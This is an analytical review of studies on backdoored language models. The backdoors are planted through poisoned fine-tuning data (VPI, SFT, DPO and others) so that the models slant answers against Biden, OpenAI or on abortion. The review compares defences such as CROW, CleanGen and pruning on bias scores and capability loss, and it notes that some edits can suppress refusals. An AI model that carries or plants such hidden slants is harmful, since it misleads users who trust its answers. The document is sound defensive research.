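The judge model rates an answer's tone without seeing the question, and a negative tone can be very different from a bias.

Suppose a user asks whether a politician's health policy worked. One answer says that opponents called the policy a cruel and disastrous betrayal, then explains why the evidence doesn't support that claim. Another calmly lists three of the policy's failures and leaves out its main successes. The first could easily get a higher negativity score, although the second is more biased. A judge that isn't given the question would also be less likely to detect what the answer leaves out.

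This could affect the comparison between VPI and SFT. GPT-4's hostile answers may be more openly critical than Llama 2's, in which case VPI would score higher even if both models were equally biased. CROW may also have removed the hostile tone from the SFT models but left some of the selective emphasis. Answers that score 0.10 sound mild but may still be unfair.

The score might also explain part of VPI's largest increase after CROW, on Biden with the concatenated version at a ratio of 100%. Retraining may have strengthened the slant, but a simpler possibility is that CROW made the model leave out the normal part of its answers. The remaining text would then sound more negative even if the hostile part hadn't changed. The score of the plain version, which had no normal part to lose, rose much less. Reading the answers would show whether this happened.

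Das and colleagues leave a comparison with human readers to future work, but the replication shows that a basic check is practical. Its author labelled 280 answers by hand and disagreed with the judge on 24. On review, the judge was wrong on 13 of these and the author on 11. Checking for bias would take longer than checking for refusals, because readers would need to know the facts.

A topic-specific score can also miss changes elsewhere in the model. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models, including some with planted sentiment, with models fine-tuned on clean data. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the backdoored models' accuracy differed from that of the clean models by −7.5 to +10 percentage points. A defence could remove a slant against Biden and leave such side effects in place, and a test limited to questions about Biden wouldn't reveal them.

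### No neutral answer to restore

When a backdoor adds an insult to an explanation of primary colours, everyone can agree that the model should drop the insult and keep the explanation. There is no agreed correction for a slanted answer about abortion, because people differ on which arguments a fair answer should include and how much space each deserves. Some would want the model to give both sides equal weight, while others would want it to follow the evidence or decline to answer.

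Das and colleagues avoid this problem by using the original Llama 2 as the standard. This is reasonable in an experiment, but two models can both score 0.13 and disagree on every question, so matching the original's score doesn't mean a defence has restored its answers. It is also unclear what score a defence should aim for. After CROW, the plain SFT model trained only on hostile answers about OpenAI scored 0.10. That is slightly better than the clean model if less negativity is always better, but slightly worse if the aim is to restore the original.

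Scores also depend on the base model. The clean 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.13 on all three topics, while the clean 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.14 on abortion, 0.12 on OpenAI and 0.10 on Biden. These differences are small, and there is no more reason to call one score neutral than another.

Hughes and colleagues point out that models have many harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors. An instruction to respond in Spanish, for example, reliably changes the output language. They argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wanted, since trying to remove every conditional behaviour would produce many false alarms. Opinions raise the same problem, because clean models have biases too.

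The defender could ask the model the same question about similar people, such as several presidents, and compare the answers. This would reveal a large difference in treatment even without an agreed neutral answer. But presidents have different records, so some differences would be justified, and the defender would still have to decide which ones.

### How to separate the explanations

The most useful next experiment would be to swap the training answers used by VPI and SFT. Das and colleagues could train one model with VPI's settings on answers written by Llama 2, and another with SFT's settings on answers written by GPT-4. They already have the other two combinations. The backdoor should survive CROW in the first model if VPI's settings make it durable, and in the second if GPT-4's text does.

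A fuller experiment would also vary the trigger. For each combination, the researchers would train one model to give slanted answers whenever a user raises the topic, and another to do so only when a trigger word is also present. They would save each model at several points during training to compare backdoors that produced equally hostile answers before the defence. They would also measure the jumps between layers before applying CROW.

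Each model would then go through CROW and, separately, plain fine-tuning with the same examples, learning rate and number of steps. The clean model would also go through both, to show how much each treatment changes its opinions when there is no backdoor to remove. Human readers would compare the answers with the clean model's answers to the same questions, without knowing which model wrote which.

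| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Topic triggers are harder to remove | Backdoors with topic triggers survive more often when everything else is the same |
| Stronger backdoors resist more | The more hostile versions of the same backdoor survive more often |
| GPT-4's text is more durable | Backdoors trained on it survive under both sets of training settings |
| Fluent slants don't disturb the layers | The backdoors with the smallest jumps survive CROW, and CROW does no better on them than plain fine-tuning |
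| The score is misleading | Readers still find a slant in models that the judge rates as clean |

More than one of these explanations could be true. The experiment would also need to cover several topics, since VPI's resistance on Biden and OpenAI was so different from its resistance on abortion. Training and treating the models would be fairly quick, because CROW takes only a few minutes on a model of this size. Most of the effort would go into finding readers who know enough about each topic to recognise a slant.

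## What does removal cost?

Das and colleagues include damage to the model from backdoor removal among the attacker's goals. An attacker who can't stop a defender from removing a backdoor may still benefit if the removal ruins the model, because the defender then has to choose between a biased model and a useless one. In their results, CROW often forces something like this choice, while CleanGen avoids it but requires running a second model. The results for CROW are hard to interpret, though, because neither they nor Min and colleagues report how CROW affects the general ability of a model without a backdoor.

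### General ability after CROW and CleanGen

The table gives the mean MMLU scores of the Llama-2-7B models with hostile backdoors. The clean model scores 0.46, and guessing would score about 0.25.

| Attack | Variant | No defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Plain | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| CBA | Concatenated | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| EmbedX | Plain | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
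| EmbedX | Concatenated | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| VPI | Plain | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| VPI | Concatenated | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| SFT | Plain | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| SFT | Concatenated | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| DPO | Plain | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| DPO | Concatenated | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

(Five of these means differ from the printed ones. The paper gives 0.39 for concatenated DPO without a defence, but its 12 individual results average 0.43. It also gives 0.24 for SFT and DPO after CleanGen, although none of the individual results is below 0.44. These look like averaging errors, and the paper's own text says that CleanGen hardly affects utility.)

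Random guessing on MMLU would score about 0.25. The clean model's score of 0.46 is 0.21 above that level, while the SFT models' score of 0.32 after CROW is only 0.07 above it, so about two-thirds of the ability that MMLU can detect has gone. Some models with favourable backdoors scored even lower after CROW. Two of the DPO models scored 0.11 and 0.12, so far below guessing that they were probably failing to answer in the required format.

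When CROW was used on the concatenated version of virtual prompt injection (VPI), most of the slant remained and the average MMLU score fell from 0.46 to 0.33. For the models biased against Joe Biden, it fell to 0.30.

The plain DPO models had lost much of their ability before CROW was applied. Their average score was only 0.36, largely because three models biased against Biden scored between 0.19 and 0.23, while the other nine averaged 0.41. Das and colleagues measure the loss of ability after removal against a model without a backdoor, so their figure includes the damage done by the attack. By that measure the plain DPO models lost 0.17, of which CROW caused only 0.07.

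The ranking of the attacks also depends on the measure. Das and colleagues say that, among the attacks with topic triggers, removal does the least harm to models attacked with VPI. This is true of the final scores, but CROW lowered the scores of the concatenated VPI models by 0.13 and those of the SFT models by only 0.11.

CleanGen scored well partly because its reference model was the clean Llama 2. A weaker reference model might have lowered its scores.

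### Do backdoors share weights with useful skills?

Das and colleagues suggest that CROW harmed the SFT and DPO models so much because the backdoor and some useful skills depend on the same weights. They start from the CleanGen results, where some of these models scored 0.47 or 0.48, slightly above the clean model. CleanGen can only replace the suspect model's tokens with the clean model's, so they reason that the extra correct answers must come from the suspect model, and that the backdoor training must have improved its general ability as well as adding the slant. On their account, CROW changes the shared weights, so the model loses the useful skills along with the backdoor.

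They think VPI may be different because its training answers came from GPT-4, whereas training on Llama 2's own answers may have reinforced what the model already knew. They say this idea needs further study.

The gain of 0.01 may not reflect any new skill. Without a defence, the SFT models scored 0.43, below the clean model's 0.46, so the training had reduced their ability overall. Two models that make different mistakes can also do better together than either does alone, and this could account for the gain. The 13-billion-parameter model showed no such gain either. Its clean version scored 0.52, and its backdoored versions averaged 0.50 to 0.51 with CleanGen.

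The size of the loss is another difficulty for this hypothesis. If CROW had only removed skills that the backdoor training added, the MMLU scores should have returned to about 0.46. They fell to 0.32, so CROW must have damaged abilities that Llama 2 had from the start. The hypothesis could still be right if the backdoor training moved old skills into the weights it changed, but that is a much stronger claim, and it can't be tested with the MMLU scores.

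### The missing control

The simplest way to measure how much CROW itself lowers MMLU scores would be to apply it to the clean Llama 2 and run MMLU again. If the score fell from 0.46 to 0.40, CROW would lower any model's score by about 0.06, and the losses of 0.04 to 0.06 for CBA, EmbedX and plain VPI would be unrelated to their backdoors. If the score stayed at 0.46, the backdoors or the training that planted them would have caused those losses. The published tables don't include this test.

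Min and colleagues used a clean Llama-2-7B in their jailbreak test, but they report only how often the jailbreaks succeeded. Their main results don't include a clean model's MT-Bench score.

Some of the SFT models are a reasonable substitute for the missing control, because their backdoors didn't work. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, the plain SFT models were on average no more negative than the clean model. CROW therefore had no measurable slant to remove, but it damaged these models as much as it damaged the strongly biased ones.

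| Plain SFT models, average of three topics | Negativity before CROW | MMLU before CROW | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning ratio 5% | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Poisoning ratio 100% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The favourable SFT backdoors also had little effect on the answers, yet CROW lowered those models' average MMLU score from 0.44 to 0.32. The damage from removal in these cases seems to have had little to do with the backdoor's strength.

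CROW lowered the CBA models' scores by only 0.04, so the size of the drop does depend on something. The attacks used different training methods and settings, and some of these may leave a model easier to damage. The effect may not be a stable property of the attack, because the order changed in the larger model, where CBA lost slightly more than SFT. CROW lowered the scores of the hostile CBA models from 0.52 to 0.44 (plain) and 0.43 (concatenated), and those of both kinds of SFT model from 0.49 to 0.42.

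A second control would help separate these possibilities. The researchers could fine-tune the clean model on benign examples alone, using the SFT settings, and then apply CROW. If its score also fell to about 0.32, ordinary fine-tuning would be enough to make a model vulnerable to CROW, and there would be much less reason to favor the shared-weights hypothesis.

### Worse than what?

The same score can make CROW look helpful or harmful. The table gives MT-Bench scores from tests by Min and colleagues, averaged over five attacks.

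| Model and target | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment steering | 2.51 | 5.27 | 2.21 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.27 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment steering | 2.65 | 5.48 | 2.76 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.55 | 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment steering | 3.41 | 5.30 | 2.12 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 5.18 | 5.11 | 2.76 | 4.54 |

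In the first row, CROW raises the score from 2.51 to 3.77, which supports the paper's claim that CROW preserves helpfulness. But plain fine-tuning on the same 100 clean examples raises it to 5.27, and CleanGen scores between 4.81 and 4.91 on the same five backdoors. CROW therefore leaves the model much less helpful than either alternative does.

The undefended models are a poor baseline because the attacks had badly damaged some of them. One of the five sentiment-steering backdoors left Llama-2-7B with a score of 1.00. Almost any further training on good answers would improve a model like that, and CROW includes such training. With the refusal backdoors, where the undefended models were in better condition, CROW lowered the scores of all three models. It also scored below plain fine-tuning in every row.

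Fine-tuning is a fairer comparison for judging how much the smoothing lowers the score, although fine-tuning often left the backdoor in place. For the BadNets sentiment-steering backdoor in Llama-2-7B, the model scored 5.35 after fine-tuning, 4.15 after training for smoothness without the adversarial step, and 3.80 after the full method. Unless other differences in the training settings were responsible, making the layers smoother caused most of the drop, and the adversarial step caused the rest.

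The defender has some control over this loss through the weight α, which sets how strongly CROW enforces smoothness. In CodeLlama-7B, raising α from 5.5 to 11 cut the success rate of the code backdoor from 0.87% to zero and lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23. Even an α of 0.5 reduced the success rate to 4.35%. A defender might well accept the small remaining risk to keep a more useful model, but couldn't measure that risk without knowing the trigger.

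CROW sometimes raised MT-Bench scores and consistently lowered MMLU scores, but these results don't show that it improves writing and harms factual knowledge. The two studies used different backdoors, and neither reports both tests for the same treated model. Someone deciding whether to use a repaired model should compare it with the alternatives. In Das and colleagues' experiments, one alternative is the original Llama 2, which anyone can download and which outscored every model that CROW repaired.

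### Time and memory

CROW takes a few minutes of training and doesn't slow the model down afterwards, but CleanGen slows generation because it has to check every answer. *CleanGen* reports that each token took 1.30 times as long on average with the defence, ranging from 1.19 to 1.50 times depending on the attack, in tests on 30 harmful prompts per attack.

The slowdown depends on k, the number of tokens the suspect model writes before each check, and on q, the probability that CleanGen replaces a given token. The paper estimates it as

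time ratio = (k + 1) / E, where E = [1 − (1 − q)^k] / q

The numerator is the work in one round, which is k steps by the suspect model and one by the reference model. E is the average number of tokens that CleanGen keeps or replaces per round. If k is 4 and q is 0.05, E is about 3.7 and the ratio is about 1.35. The ratio is 2 when k is 1, and it rises again when k is large. The measured averages followed this pattern, at 1.85 for k = 1, 1.30 for k = 4 and 1.93 for k = 20.

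The formula treats a step by either model as equally slow, so it would underestimate the slowdown from a large reference model. CleanGen should usually run slightly faster on ordinary prompts than on triggered ones, because it replaces fewer tokens.

Das and colleagues say that keeping two models in memory doubles the computational overhead. That is about right for memory when the models are the same size, but not for time. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes and two take up 28, before counting the memory needed to process a prompt. A 24-gigabyte graphics card could therefore hold one model but not both. With a 13-billion-parameter reference model, the total would be about 40 gigabytes. A company that serves many users might find this acceptable, but someone running a model at home might not be able to use CleanGen.

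CROW soon takes less total computing time than CleanGen. Min and colleagues needed 2.2 minutes to treat Llama-2-7B. With a 30% slowdown, CleanGen would add that much time to answers that normally take a little over seven minutes to write. However, this comparison leaves out the quality of the answers. If CROW has made the model less capable, that affects users every time they ask a question.

### Pruning

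Pruning adds no computation when the model runs, but it reduced helpfulness more than any other defense tested in *CleanGen*. It lowered the MT-Bench score of a model with a brand-promotion backdoor from 6.10 to 2.20, and that of a model with a harmful-compliance backdoor from 5.81 to 2.30. Fine-tuning the pruned models raised their scores to only 3.76 and 4.03. The paper's own defense, also called CleanGen, changed the score by at most 0.12 in any of the five tests.

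The amount of pruning probably matters a lot. Min and colleagues deleted 35% of the weights in their Llama models and 65% in Mistral. In models with refusal backdoors, the average score fell by 0.12 for Llama-2-7B but by 2.42 for Mistral. Even after this pruning, the backdoors in Mistral worked more than half the time.

### Small changes in ordinary answers

Lin and colleagues say that Locphylax, which plants two known backdoors and trains them away, keeps accuracy and general utility within 0.5% of the original model's. In their film-review tests, average accuracy rose in all three models, from 93.45% to 94.59% in Mistral-7B, from 95.10% to 95.43% in Llama-3-8B and from 94.27% to 94.38% in Qwen2.5-7B. The largest fall for any single backdoor was 0.47 percentage points. The other defences they tested mostly did well too, although one lowered Mistral's average to 89.66%.

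Accuracy on film reviews is a narrow measure, however, because a model can keep sorting reviews correctly while getting worse at other tasks. Any test that counts correct answers can also miss changes in the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.10, and a defence changes these to 0.70 and 0.30. A test that scores only the most likely answer will show no difference, but a user who gets randomly sampled answers will see "no" three times as often.

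Kim and colleagues use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to detect such changes. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · log[P(token) / Q(token)]

and it equals zero only when the two are identical. In the example above, taking P as the original probabilities, it is about 0.12. They report that NEEDLE, their method of editing a known trigger's effect out of the weights, had the lowest KL divergence of the defences they tested and changed the model's capability very little.

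One standard for a defence is that the edited model should answer ordinary prompts as the backdoored model did before the edit. This standard is practical because a defender can check it without a clean model. But if the attack has already made the model worse at ordinary tasks, a low KL divergence between the edited and backdoored models on those tasks means that the defence has preserved the damage.

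### Lost refusals

A defence can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, as happened when Kim and colleagues removed a backdoor's direction without protecting refusals. Protecting only the direction most strongly linked to refusal wasn't enough, because most of the overlap with the backdoor lay outside it. They report that NEEDLE changed the model's safety very little when four directions were protected. The risk isn't surprising, since Arditi and colleagues, whom they cite, had already used the same kind of edit to suppress refusals on purpose.

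Retraining may carry a similar risk. Min and colleagues credit their fine-tuning baseline to a 2024 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* CROW also fine-tunes chat models on ordinary instructions, so it could weaken their refusals too. Weaker refusals wouldn't show up in MMLU scores, and a model that had them could still score well on MT-Bench.

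The closest thing to a safety check on CROW is its jailbreak test, and the result was favourable. But a jailbreak can fail either because the model refuses or because it has become too impaired to give a harmful answer. The second explanation is a real possibility, because CodeLlama had lost some of its helpfulness at an α of 11, the value that stopped the most jailbreaks. Scoring the clean model's answers to ordinary questions before and after CROW would help to distinguish the two explanations.
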